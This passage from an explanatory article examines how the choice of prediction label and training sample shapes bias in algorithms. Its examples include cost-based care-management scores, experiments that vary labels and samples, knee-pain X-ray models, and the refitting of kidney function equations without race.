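The enrolled patients accounted for 3.3% of all active chronic conditions in the data. Patients picked at random from those with the same scores would have accounted for 3.4%, and patients picked by predicted health for 6.4%. The researchers conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the algorithm's bias, but it is not clear from these numbers that they corrected any of it.

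This does not necessarily mean that the doctors judged badly. Enrolment also depended on administrative factors, such as which practice a patient attended and whether the patient lived in a nursing home. Doctors may also have been looking for people the programme could help, who are not always the sickest. But a hospital could not have relied on its doctors to make up for the cost label.

### How far the evidence reaches

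Burghard also objected that the study covered only one academic medical centre. This is a limitation for the findings about doctors and for the exact percentages in the label experiment. It matters less for the central result, which the manufacturer reproduced on national data, though only for people with commercial insurance.

The measure of health is a more awkward problem, because it counts a chronic condition only if someone has diagnosed and recorded it, and people who see doctors less often receive fewer diagnoses. If the same barriers that reduce Black patients' bills also reduce their diagnoses, the true gap at the 97th percentile is probably larger than 4.8 chronic conditions against 3.8. The blood tests and blood pressure readings help because they do not depend on a doctor's diagnosis, but only patients who come in for a test have results.

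The proposed remedy, a count of chronic conditions, has the same weakness as the diabetes models trained on doctors' diagnoses, so the label gap is smaller than with cost but probably not zero. The count is also a poor guide to how severe each condition is. The researchers acknowledge that health has no single, precise measure, and they present chronic conditions as one reasonable label among several.

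Not every cost model fails this test. In *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, Rode and Leida (2020) applied it to two models that Milliman, their employer, offers for the same purpose. The models predict cost from a year of diagnoses and other claims data, but do not use past costs. One of them showed no sign of the racial gap. In a sample of Medicare patients matched for age, the top 3% of Black patients by that model's score had 21.5 chronic conditions on average, and the top 3% of White patients had 21.7.

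Rode and Leida think that leaving out past costs helped, which fits the earlier example of a model whose inputs revealed only need. But their data do not test this idea well. In the matched sample, Black and White patients had almost the same number of recorded conditions (9.4 and 9.3), and the Black patients cost slightly more ($978 a month against $915). The insurance claims did not show the shortfall in spending that caused the problem in the 2019 study, so a model that used past costs might also have passed. Rode and Leida also had no laboratory results, and they concede that their method misses illnesses that no doctor has recorded.

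### Cost labels after 2019

Officials reacted quickly. On 25 October 2019, New York's financial services superintendent and health commissioner wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive. They told the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it, Government Technology reported. In December, Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker wrote to two federal agencies and five large health companies. They asked whether the companies routinely audited their algorithms for bias and asked for answers by the end of the month, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Senators seek answers from CMS, private payers on potential racial bias*.

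The manufacturer's repair is harder to trace. The 2019 paper describes an unpaid collaboration with the company that aimed to include better health measures in a future version. Nextgov's *Senators Want to Know How FTC, CMS Will Prevent Bias* (December 2019) described the company as still working on a fix. Neither account establishes that hospitals ever received a product with a new label, and the 84% reduction comes from a trial rather than a programme in operation.

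Later rules did not always cover the use of algorithms to decide which patients get a nurse. In July 2024, New York's Department of Financial Services told insurers to test their AI systems for unfair discrimination, but Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says* describes guidance about underwriting and pricing.

The study had a clearer influence on how researchers audit models. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* uses cost and need as its example of label bias, and tells auditors to ask whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes a similar case, in which a hospital algorithm predicted how long patients would stay so that case managers could prioritise those with short expected stays and get them home sooner. Patients from poorer postcodes tended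 to stay longer, so the algorithm would have directed help away from them. The developers noticed this and abandoned the algorithm before deployment.

Cost labels are still in use. Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, write that care management programmes in Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, typically use scores that predict either future cost or future emergency and hospital use to choose 3–5% of members. The second kind of score is closer to the avoidable-cost label in the 2019 experiment.

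Massachusetts General Hospital, for example, has a programme that finds most eligible patients with a machine learning algorithm, according to *Care Coordination Engagement Patterns in Long-Term Patients* (Oreskovic, Allon and Erwin, 2025). The algorithm looks for people with several chronic conditions and a high predicted risk of becoming "high-cost high utilizers". The programme's primary aim is to reduce the use of health care, so the label is at least close to the hospital's stated goal. The study did not examine whether Black and White patients with the same score were equally ill.

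Sheth and colleagues also tested the assumption that the neediest patients will benefit most. Health systems look for these patients because of that assumption, and the 2019 study had left it unchallenged. A comatose patient on a ventilator has enormous needs but little use for a care coordinator, while someone who has just started insulin may need only a little help to avoid a crisis. If the programme's purpose is to do as much good as possible with limited places, need is itself a proxy for benefit.

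The study covered 9,266 adults on Medicaid in Washington State, all from the 30% with the highest predicted risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay. One group of clinics continued to rank these patients by risk. The other began to rank them by how much a model predicted care management would reduce that risk. Staff received a ranked list each month without knowing which method had produced it. The clinics that switched had 92.4 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 member-months (a month of coverage for one person) than the clinics that ranked by risk, with a 95% confidence interval of 72 to 113. The effects were similar across racial and ethnic groups.

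That is a large effect for reordering a list, and there are reasons for caution. Waymark, the company that ran the service, decided with the clinics which of them would switch, so this was not a randomised trial. Several of the researchers work for Waymark, which earns its money by reducing hospital use. The benefit score also still measures visits rather than health, so it could overlook a patient who needs care but rarely seeks it.

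## Experiments that change the label or the sample separately

The three models in the cost audit differed only in their labels, so the experiment could not show how a different sample would have affected the results. A fuller comparison would also vary who is in the training data while keeping the label fixed, and judge every model against the same target. Researchers can rarely do this, because if they had a record of the target, they would normally have trained on it. They usually simulate the target instead, or deliberately add errors to labels they treat as correct. A few have had a better measurement of the same patients.

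### Buying more labels

Labels often cost money because somebody has to examine each case. In active learning, a model starts with a few labelled examples and an algorithm chooses which ones to pay for next. Li and colleagues compared five ways of choosing, the last three of which aim to reduce bias:

- Random sampling picks any example.
- Uncertainty sampling picks the example the model is least sure about.
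- Adaptive sampling checks which group the model currently serves worse and draws more examples from it.
- A variant of adaptive sampling picks the least certain examples from that group.
- Fair active learning weighs the model's uncertainty against the expected reduction in the gap between groups.

Their first dataset came from the 1994 US census. The label was whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, which was true of about 31% of men and 11% of women. They treated income as a proxy for something like a person's contribution to the economy. They had no data on that contribution, so they simulated it by switching randomly chosen low-earning women to "high" until the share labeled "high" was the same for both sexes. The algorithms started with five men and five women and acquired labels one at a time, up to a limit of 200.

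With fair active learning, the model was more accurate for women than for men when measured against the income labels, and the gap narrowed as the data grew. Measured against the simulated target, the model was less accurate for women, and the gap widened. An algorithm that used the income labels to find the worse-served group would have picked men. Someone using the labels to choose the fairest of the five methods would have picked uncertainty sampling, which was the least fair when measured against the target.

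Part of this result is built into the simulation. About a fifth of all women ended up with a low income and a high target, and because they were chosen at random, nothing in their records distinguished them from other low earners. A model that predicted income perfectly would get the target right for every man but wrong for all of these women, so its accuracy on the target would be about 20 percentage points lower for women, even though its accuracy on the labels would be equal. Adding more income labels moves a model towards that result. The experiment therefore illustrates the label gap well but cannot be used to estimate its size in a real labour market, and Li and colleagues do not present it as an estimate of anyone's economic contribution.

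Li and colleagues' second dataset was 1,471 tweets labelled for offensive language. As the target they used labels from an earlier project rather than simulated ones. In that project, at least three workers had judged each tweet after being told to consider its context. About ten other workers had also labelled each tweet, and for training Li and colleagues took the label from whichever of these was most biased against African American English. With uncertainty sampling, the accuracy gap shrank towards zero when measured on the biased labels but grew when measured on the target labels. The wrong group again appeared worse off when judged by the biased labels.

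The tweet experiment is stronger evidence because real people supplied both sets of labels. But its training labels were a deliberate worst case, and the better labels may contain some of the same prejudice, which would hide part of the gap. The two experiments show that more data with a bad label can make a disparity worse. Neither included a model trained on the target, so they don't show how much a better label would have helped.

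### Damaging the labels or the sample

Ceccon and colleagues changed the sample and the labels separately in the same datasets. They treated the existing labels as correct and damaged only the training data. In some runs they removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group's members. In others they kept everyone but switched the same percentages of that group's positive labels to negative, such as marking sick women as healthy. They measured how much more often the model detected positive cases in the advantaged group than in the disadvantaged group. The table gives this gap in percentage points for four of their eight comparisons.

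| Data (groups compared) | Undamaged | Whole group removed | 20% of its positive labels switched | All of its positive labels switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (men, women) | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Skin photographs (light, dark skin) | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 |
| Income (men, women) | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Employment (White, other) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

For chest X-rays, training without any women did less harm than mislabelling a fifth of the sick women. In the employment data, neither change did much harm. The statistical theory of label bias predicts this for the switched labels, because the inputs in the employment data reveal little about a person's race. A model could use them to tell a randomly chosen White person from a randomly chosen member of another group only 68% of the time, whereas men's chest X-rays could be told from women's more than 99% of the time.

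Ceccon and colleagues also altered the labels and the sample together. With a fifth of the positive labels switched, leaving out the disadvantaged group produced a smaller gap than including it in six of the eight comparisons. They conclude that omitting a group may sometimes be better than including it with biased labels, but most of the differences were smaller than the variation between repeated runs. A safer conclusion is that adding people with bad labels brought no clear benefit.

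Removing a group does little harm if the model can learn the same relationship between inputs and outcome from the remaining data. This was probably true of several of these datasets, but may not be true of others. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues recommend starting with representative data and suggest collecting extra records from groups whose data follow a different pattern. The switched labels were also unusual in that every error went against the same group.

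In *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025) used naturally occurring label errors to test models that outline tumours on breast cancer scans. Each of the 1,506 patients in their dataset had two outlines, one that an expert had drawn or corrected and one from an automated system that did worse on younger women. They trained on 349 patients from each of three age groups and scored each model by the overlap between its outlines and the experts', where 1 is a perfect match.

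The model trained on expert outlines scored 0.730 for patients aged 40 or under and 0.770 for the oldest group. The model trained on automated outlines scored 0.680 and 0.746. The worse labels lowered the score more for the younger patients, even though the age groups were equal in size, and the gap widened by 66%, from 0.040 to 0.066. Parikh and colleagues tested whether the age groups differed within each model, but did not report a test of whether the gap differed between the models.

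They also changed the sample, by giving every age group the same mix of easy and hard cases. The gap fell only from 0.040 to 0.036. It was also present with the better labels, the expert outlines. Younger patients' tumours were 66% larger on average and varied more in size, so their scans may have been harder to learn from.

In another experiment, Parikh and colleagues replaced the expert outlines with automated ones for the best-labelled cases in one age group. They found no meaningful effect and concluded that the disparity did not depend on a small set of high-quality labels. But a case counted as "best-labelled" only if its automated outline already closely matched the expert's, so the swap changed very little.

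The automated outlines also distorted the audit. Using them to evaluate the model trained on expert outlines made its gap look 40% larger than it was, whereas the labels in Li and colleagues' experiments made disparities look smaller. An auditor who knows that the labels are biased therefore still may not know whether they hide a disparity or exaggerate it.

### Adding an input

When developers find that a model is less accurate for one group, they often give it more information about each person. The diabetes models of Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, which all used the same survey participants, show how much the success of this approach depends on the label.

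The researchers first trained a model on the combined label of blood tests and diagnoses, with age and body mass index as the only inputs. Among people with an estimated risk of 1%, about 0.5% of White people and 1.6% of Asian people had diabetes. If doctors used this model to offer screening to everyone with an estimated risk above 1.5%, they would miss nearly 14% of Asian patients who could expect to benefit and would offer screening to about 9% of White patients who could not.

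Adding race and ethnicity to the inputs corrected these systematic errors. Adding them did not fix the model trained on doctors' diagnoses alone, so the extra information helped only when the label was good.

With a biased label, an extra input can even do harm, and Zanger-Tishler and colleagues work out when. They criticise the "kitchen sink" approach, in which developers give a model every available input on the assumption that it will ignore the useless ones. Suppose a model predicts a label L from inputs X, and its developers add another input, Z. If f(X) and f(X, Z) are the best predictions of the label without and with Z, the change in squared error against the target T is

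E[(T − f(X, Z))²] − E[(T − f(X))²] = V − 2C.

Among people with the same X, V is the average variance that Z adds to the predictions, and C is the average covariance between those predictions and the target. When the label is the target, C equals V and the error against the target falls by V. When C is zero or negative, that error rises by at least V. V is also the amount by which Z improves the fit to the label, so an input that makes predictions of the label much more accurate can make predictions of the target much worse.

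Their main example is a model that judges might use to decide whether to detain someone. The target is future offending, the label is future arrest, and the extra input is how heavily the police patrol the person's neighbourhood. Two people may have the same number of past arrests while only one lives in a heavily policed area. Police there catch a larger share of offences, so this person has probably committed fewer. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, this person is also less likely to offend in future, but more likely to be arrested. A model trained on arrests therefore rates this person as the higher risk, even though the other is more likely to offend.

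Zanger-Tishler and colleagues model this with equations in which every variable has a variance of 1. With their settings and no link between neighbourhood and behaviour, adding neighbourhood as a predictor reduces the squared error for arrests from 0.95 to 0.84 but increases the error for offending from 0.98 to 1.14. Predicting the average for everyone would give an error of 1, so the model that includes neighbourhood predicts offending less accurately than the average does.

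They then turned to 25,918 real felony arrests in one US county. Their simple model predicted rearrest from age and past arrests, and their complex model also used whether the arrest was in a heavily policed district. Nobody had recorded actual offending, so they simulated it under a range of assumptions. The simple model ranked people better if those arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record, while the complex model did better if those people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The arrest data cannot show which is true, so the choice of inputs depends on a judgement about policing and crime.

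Zanger-Tishler and colleagues ran a more direct test on the health data released with the cost audit. They trained two models to predict cost. The complex model used 150 inputs, including age, sex, race and past spending, while the simple one used only the 128 that described current health. They then counted how many of each model's selected patients had at least three chronic conditions the following year. At every programme size they tried, the simple model found more of these high-need patients and selected more Black patients.

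Here the developers could improve the result without changing the label or adding patients. This fits the hypothetical example in which a cost model ranked everyone correctly because its inputs revealed only need. But the simple model left out 22 inputs, so the comparison does not show whether past spending, race or something else caused the harm. The released data are also synthetic, generated to resemble the original records while protecting patients' privacy.

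### Pain as the label for knee X-rays

In 2021, two of the researchers behind the cost audit and three colleagues published a study of knee osteoarthritis that changed the label and also varied the sample. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues rightly cite it as evidence that training on the true label can reduce racial inequities, but it is also some of the best evidence that a diverse sample matters.

Black patients with knee osteoarthritis report more pain than White patients, even when radiologists grade their X-rays as equally severe. The extra pain may have causes outside the knee, such as stress, or the grades may miss something in the knee that causes pain. Doctors developed the standard 0-to-4 grading scale decades ago in White British populations. Researchers had trained neural networks to reproduce these grades, but such networks would also miss whatever the grades miss.

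The team instead trained a network to predict each patient's own pain score from the X-ray. The network also predicted the radiologist's grade and 18 other features of the image, as a secondary task to help it learn. The data covered 4,172 patients in the United States, and the team set aside 1,295 of them to test the network.

Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse on a 100-point scale. Among patients whom radiologists graded the same, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for 9% of it. Among patients with the same network score, the gap was 6.1 points, so the network accounted for 43% (95% confidence interval 33% to 56%). The network also explained more of the gaps in pain by income (32%, against 16% for the grade) and education (30% against 8%).

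The researchers then retrained the network without any Black patients. For comparison, they trained five networks on sets of the same size that kept the Black patients and left out some of the others. The network trained without Black patients accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the radiologists' grades did. The five networks trained on diverse sets averaged 4.9 times as much.

Those multiples correspond to roughly 21% and 45% of the gap. By this estimate, changing the label from grades to pain raised the explained share from 9% to 21% without any Black patients in the training data. Including them added another 24 points, about twice the gain from changing the label.

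A diverse sample might have helped less with the old label. As a check on their methods, the researchers trained a network on the same diverse patients to predict the radiologists' grades, and its predictions matched the grades closely. They did not report how much of the pain gap this network explained, but it was probably about as little as the grades themselves did. The diverse sample seems to have been valuable because the new label let the network learn what was different about those patients' knees. Removing every Black patient is also more extreme than the underrepresentation in most medical datasets.

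Three checks make it much less likely that the network simply recognised race from the X-ray and predicted more pain for Black patients. Its score remained strongly associated with pain after the researchers controlled for race, income and education. It also predicted pain better than the grades did within each racial group. When the researchers trained it on data from four of the study's five sites and tested it on the fifth, it still explained 31% of the racial gap in pain on average, against 7% for the grades. Nobody knows, however, which features of the knee the network was using.

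The practical benefit is less certain. The researchers estimated that replacing the grade with the network's score would raise the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for joint replacement from 11% to 22%. But they had no data on whether those patients would have done well after surgery, and pain is itself a proxy for how much an operation would help.

### When the better label is unknown

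Park, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Bias in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, studied 42,525 Medicaid patients with opioid use disorder but had no measure comparable to the knee patients' own reports of pain. They imagined a health system that had too few places for medication treatment and wanted to offer them to the patients at highest risk. In their data, 24.1% of White patients and 8.6% of Black patients had received this treatment.

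Researchers trained models on the same patients with four different labels. Each label marked a patient as high-risk for being in the top tenth on one measure: total cost, emergency room costs, the cost of emergency psychiatric admissions, or the number of psychiatric diagnoses. The direction of the apparent bias depended on the label, with the two psychiatric labels favouring White patients and the other two favouring Black patients. Total cost had put Black patients at a disadvantage in the hospital audit but favoured them here, although the Black patients selected using this label were still sicker than the White ones.

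Park and colleagues also tried reweighting the training records by group and label. This reduced the difference in selection rates in most of their tests. With total cost as the label, however, the reweighted model correctly flagged 37 more White patients and 8 fewer Black patients. Reweighting helps whichever group looks disadvantaged according to the label, so it cannot show whether that group is actually disadvantaged.

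Park and colleagues recommend the psychiatric labels because these relate most directly to addiction and mental health. Their choice is reasonable, but it is a judgement about what the programme is for, and they acknowledge having had no gold standard to check it against.

Their records have another limitation, which would remain whichever of the four labels was used. Patients who received medication had fewer emergency visits, and White patients received it almost three times as often. Some White patients may look low-risk because they were already getting the treatment the programme would offer, much as pneumonia patients with asthma looked low-risk because of their intensive care. Since places in the programme are limited, a trial could assign them at random to estimate which patients would avoid a crisis if treated.

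## Kidney function equations refitted without race

Kidney researchers can measure the quantity they want to predict by infusing a substance that the kidneys filter out, such as iothalamate, and timing how quickly it leaves the blood or reaches the urine. The researchers who tried four different labels for patients with opioid addiction had no comparable measure of need to check them against. The kidney test is too slow and expensive for routine care, but thousands of research participants have had it, so the developers of the main kidney equations had labels that closely match the target. The equations are therefore a good test of whether a more representative sample can make up for a poor input.

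### Creatinine as a stand-in for filtration

Muscles produce creatinine at a fairly steady rate, and the kidneys filter it out. When a patient's creatinine level is stable, the body is removing as much as it makes. If filtration did all of the removing, then

GFR = creatinine produced per minute / creatinine concentration in the blood.

A patient who loses half of their kidney filtration has about twice as much creatinine in the blood. But the level is also 15% higher in a patient with healthy kidneys who produces 15% more creatinine than average. A blood test measures only the concentration, so an equation has to estimate production. Age and sex help because older people and women have less muscle on average, and so produce less creatinine.

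*Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* (Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware, 2023) lists many other influences on creatinine levels. The kidneys secrete some creatinine as well as filtering it, and the antibiotic trimethoprim reduces that secretion, which raises the blood level without changing filtration. Diet, pregnancy, obesity, high blood sugar and severe muscle damage can also affect creatinine. None of the standard creatinine equations includes these as inputs.

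### Where the multipliers came from

The MDRD equation is named after the Modification of Diet in Renal Disease trial, which tested low-protein diets and strict blood pressure control in people with kidney disease and measured GFR in 1,628 patients. According to *A more accurate method to estimate glomerular filtration rate from serum creatinine* (1999), the developers chose the equation's inputs by stepwise regression, which keeps the candidate variables that improve the fit. It kept ethnicity because Black patients had a higher measured GFR than other patients with the same creatinine, age and sex.

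Only 12% of the patients were Black. Mohottige and colleagues note that trial staff had assigned the patients' ethnicity, probably by looking at skin colour. The developers suggested that Black people have more muscle, but the studies they cited used convenience samples and did not use validated measures of muscle.

The original equation, which also used blood urea and albumin, multiplied the result by 1.180 for Black patients. A simpler version without those two tests used 1.212. A race term captures differences that the other inputs miss, so its size depends on which inputs the equation includes.

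In 2009 CKD-EPI pooled ten studies with 8,254 participants, 31.5% of them Black, and estimated a multiplier of 1.159 for Black patients. In *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Estimating Kidney Function in CKD*, Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2021) fitted a similar equation to 1,248 people from the Chronic Renal Insufficiency Cohort (CRIC). CRIC had set recruitment targets for race, sex and diabetes so that its participants would resemble the US population with kidney disease. The multiplier was 1.128 (95% confidence interval 1.097 to 1.159).

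| Equation | Participants | Black share | Race multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDRD, creatinine (1999) | 1,628 | 12% | 1.180, or 1.212 in the simpler version |
| CKD-EPI, creatinine (2009) | 8,254 | 31.5% | 1.159 |
| Hsu and colleagues, creatinine (2021) | 1,248 | 37% | 1.128 |
| CKD-EPI, creatinine and cystatin C (2012) | 5,352 | 39.7% | 1.080 |
| CKD-EPI, cystatin C alone (2012) | 5,352 | 39.7% | None |

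The multiplier for creatinine kept shrinking as the samples became more diverse, but the much larger change in the last two rows came from adding cystatin C, another substance in the blood, or using it in place of creatinine.

A sample can include many Black participants and still be unrepresentative. Most of the Black participants in the 2009 data came from a single study of people with high blood pressure that excluded people with diabetes. As a result, 11% of the Black participants had diabetes, compared with 37% of the others. The equation's 1.159 multiplier for Black patients may therefore partly reflect differences between studies.

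Broader samples did help in other ways. Only 34 of the MDRD patients had a GFR above 90, which is roughly normal for a young adult, and the equation underestimated GFR in healthier people. In patients with an estimate of 60 or more, its estimates were too low by a median of 10.6 millilitres a minute, compared with 3.5 for the 2009 equation. The 2009 equation's developers credit a more flexible curve, but they could fit that curve only because their data included people with healthy kidneys.

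The American multipliers also worked poorly outside the United States. Mohottige and colleagues cite studies in South Africa and Ghana in which the equations were substantially biased, and two groups of people of African descent in Europe whose kidney function the multiplier overestimated. This is a sampling problem, because the developers derived the correction from data on Black Americans and doctors applied it to people with different diets, histories and ancestry. These findings also count against the idea that the multiplier captured something common to all Black people.

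### One patient under the old and new equations

The 2009 creatinine equation is

eGFR = 141 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.018 [if female] × 1.159 [if Black].

Scr is creatinine in milligrams per decilitre. The constant κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and α is −0.329 for women and −0.411 for men. The two terms with min and max let the curve have one slope at low creatinine and a steeper one at high creatinine. The 2021 equation has the same form without the race term:

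eGFR = 142 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age × 1.012 [if female],

where α is now −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men.

For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.5, the 2009 equation gives an estimate of 141 × (3.5/0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^60, or about 17.9. The min term equals 1 because his creatinine is above 0.9. If his chart lists him as Black, the multiplier raises the estimate to 20.8. The 2021 equation gives 19.2 whatever his race.

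In the United States, patients can start building up waiting time for a kidney from a deceased donor when their eGFR is 20 or below. This man would qualify under the old equation if his chart listed him as White but not if it listed him as Black. He qualifies under the new equation either way. The effect of such changes on the waiting list became a large part of the case for reform.

The new equation also disqualifies some people who qualified under the old one. A 60-year-old White man with a creatinine of 3.3 had an estimate of 19.2 under the old equation and has 20.6 under the new one, so he no longer qualifies. For 60-year-old men, the creatinine level needed to qualify used to be about 3.2 for White patients and 3.6 for Black patients, and it is now about 3.4 for everyone.

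Each of these calculations only estimates the man's filtration rate. Kidney researchers often judge an equation by the share of its estimates that fall within 30% of the measured value, which is about 87% for the 2021 creatinine equation. An estimate of 19.2 is within 30% of any true value from about 15 to 27. The differences between the equations are small compared with that range, but they can matter a great deal to someone close to a fixed cutoff.

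### How refitting moved the error

CKD-EPI made the 2021 creatinine equation by refitting the 2009 one without race. It used the same 8,254 participants, measured GFR and type of regression. Only an input changed, which makes the comparison unusually clean. The researchers then tested several equations on 4,050 people from 12 other studies, of whom 14.3% were Black. The table shows the median error in millilitres a minute for a body of standard size.

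| Equation | Black participants | Other participants | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 creatinine, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| 2009 creatinine, multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| 2021 creatinine, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |
| 2012 cystatin C, never had race | 0.1 too high | 0.7 too low | 0.8 |
| 2021 creatinine and cystatin C, without race | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high | 3.0 |

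Some hospitals had already stopped using the race multiplier and given everyone the old non-Black estimate. This left other patients' results unchanged but made the estimates for Black patients too low by a median of 7.1 ml/min/1.73 m². Refitting the equation without race roughly halved that error, but made the estimates for other patients too high by about as much as those for Black patients were still too low. The difference in error between the groups was the same with either approach, and more than twice what it had been with the race term.

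To test whether a different mix of participants would help, CKD-EPI also refitted the race-free equation with Black participants weighted to make up from 0% to 100% of the development data. The weighting changed the error in each group but not the difference between the groups' errors. The same was true of the hypothetical blood marker that ran 10 points high in one group.

The CKD-EPI researchers conclude from this that samples should be diverse, because the mix of participants determines who bears the error. That is a good reason, but it also means that no mix could have made the creatinine equation accurate for both groups once race was removed.

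The direction of the errors is less certain than the difference in error between groups. The development studies measured GFR with iothalamate, while some of the test studies used other substances that give slightly different results. When the researchers adjusted for this, the old equation no longer overestimated GFR for Black participants and underestimated it for the others, but the difference in error between the groups did not change.

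### Looking for what race stood in for

If race stood in for unmeasured influences on creatinine, measuring those influences should make race unnecessary. Hsu and colleagues tested this with the CRIC participants, who had given far more information than a doctor normally has.

Without race, the creatinine equation underestimated GFR in Black participants by a median of 3.99 ml/min/1.73 m², and 31% of its estimates for them were within 10% of the measured value. Including race reduced the median error to 1.11 and raised that share to 42%. Replacing race with the percentage of a person's African genetic ancestry worked just as well. This is unsurprising, since the median percentage was 82.6% among participants who identified as Black and 0.2% among the rest.

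The researchers then added other measurements to see how far the 12.8% race term would shrink. Height reduced it to 12.0% and lean body mass to 12.4%. The amount of creatinine in a day's urine, which should be a good indicator of creatinine production, reduced it to 10.7%. The best combination they found left 8.7% (confidence interval 5.8% to 11.7%), so about two thirds of the race term remained unexplained. Creatinine secretion and protein intake could not account for it, because Black participants did not secrete creatinine differently and reported eating less protein.

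Muscle mass was already a doubtful explanation for higher creatinine in Black patients. Hsu, Johansen and colleagues (2008), in *Higher serum creatinine concentrations in black patients with chronic kidney disease*, studied people on haemodialysis, whose own kidneys filter very little, and found that body size and nutrition did not account for the difference. More recently, *African ancestry-enriched variants in the GATM gene* linked higher creatinine to variants of a gene involved in making creatine, which muscles turn into creatinine. These variants may explain part of the remaining difference, though social and economic factors could contribute too.

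### A second substance in the blood

Cystatin C is a small protein that nearly all cells produce at a fairly constant rate. The kidneys filter it freely and then break it down. *Point-of-Care Assessment of Kidney Function in Chronic Kidney Disease* explains that muscle mass and diet affect it less than they affect creatinine.

In Hsu and colleagues' data, cystatin C levels differed by only 0.03% between Black and non-Black participants of the same age, sex and measured GFR, with a confidence interval of about 2% either way. An equation that used only cystatin C, age and sex underestimated GFR by a median of 0.33 in Black participants and 0.29 in non-Black participants. In Black participants, it was about as accurate as the creatinine equation that included race, and adding race did not meaningfully improve it.

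These results come from volunteers with kidney disease, and the researchers tested their equations on 404 people from the same cohort. But CKD-EPI's larger test is consistent with them, since its cystatin C equation had the smallest difference between groups of any equation in the table.

For individual patients, the best race-free option was to use creatinine and cystatin C together. About 90% of the combined equation's estimates were within 30% of the measured value in each group, compared with 85% for Black participants and 89% for others with cystatin C alone. Unusual muscle mass and unusual cystatin C production usually don't occur in the same patient, so averaging the two imperfect measures cancels some of the error. However, including creatinine brings back some of its racial difference. The difference for the combined equation was 3.0, about as large as for the old creatinine equation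 with race.

The equations were always fitted to measured GFR, so the error lay in using creatinine to estimate it, which developers had corrected for with a race coefficient. Broader samples made the coefficient smaller, and removing it exposed the error it had been correcting. Measuring cystatin C removed most of the need for a race coefficient.

### Arguments over removal

The joint task force of the two US kidney organisations considered 26 ways of estimating GFR, then recommended that all laboratories adopt the 2021 creatinine equation immediately and that doctors use cystatin C more often. The 2021 creatinine equation has a larger racial difference in error than the one it replaced.

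Supporters of removing race respond that it is a poor input to a formula. Black and non-Black are social categories, there is no agreed way to classify a patient with one Black parent, and a multiplier treats an average difference between groups as a fact about each person. Mohottige and colleagues also argue that including race in equations encourages doctors to look for biological differences between races instead of the actual causes of disease.

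Another answer is that the added error is modest. By the 30% standard, the old equation was accurate for 85.1% of Black participants and 89.5% of others, and the new one for 87.2% and 86.5%. The two measures therefore give different impressions of fairness, since the medians show more systematic error, in opposite directions for the two groups, while large errors became about equally common in both.

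Black Americans develop kidney failure at two to four times the rate of White Americans, so supporters also argue that an estimate that is slightly too low may bring useful early treatment. This is a reasonable argument about care, but it concerns the risk of kidney failure, which is a different target from filtration. Doctors who want to treat high-risk patients earlier could estimate that risk directly. An outcome study summarised by I.M. Matters (2022) did find that the new creatinine equation distinguished high from low risk well within each racial group. The study supported the equation for that reason, but suggested that the version with cystatin C might be preferable.

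Hsu and colleagues object that dropping race from a creatinine equation adds systematic error, mostly for Black patients. They say their data do not support dropping it and recommend cystatin C instead. An estimate that is too low can lead a doctor to stop metformin, a common diabetes drug, or to withhold a scan that needs contrast dye. Others worried that Black patients might receive too little chemotherapy or be unable to join clinical trials.

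Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, argues that the old equation was fairer because it led to the same recommendations for Black and non-Black patients with the same measured GFR. He is also concerned that the new equation, which raised estimates for non-Black patients, would remove a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease from 5.51 million of them. CKD-EPI's own projection was about 3.2 million fewer non-Black adults with the disease and 0.6 million more Black adults. Some of those who lose the diagnosis never had the disease, but the test data suggest that the old estimates were more accurate for non-Black patients.

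Deleting the race multiplier without refitting the equation would have had a larger effect on Black adults. *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* estimated that the share with an eGFR below 60 would rise from 5.8% to 10.4%, an increase of 981,038 people.

Researchers also disputed whether the race term had been accurate in the sickest patients. Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, studied Black CRIC participants whose measured GFR was between 15 and 45. The 2009 equation overestimated GFR by an average of 3.1 with the multiplier and underestimated it by 1.7 without it. Removing the multiplier therefore seemed to improve accuracy where it mattered most.

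Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of Estimated and Measured Glomerular Filtration Rates*, replied that this came from sorting patients by the measured value. Any imperfect estimate tends to be too high among people whose true value is low and too low among those whose true value is high. They found the same pattern in non-Black participants, who get no multiplier. Among people with a measured GFR below 45, the estimates were too high by 4.0 in Black participants and 3.2 in the others. When they sorted Black participants by the estimate instead, the estimates below 45 were too low by an average of only 0.7.

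Hsu and colleagues have the stronger argument, because a doctor sees the estimate and wants to know what it implies about filtration, which is a question about calibration. Sorting patients by measured GFR shows how often the equation misses severe disease. That also matters to patients, but the two groups fared about equally on this measure with the multiplier in place.

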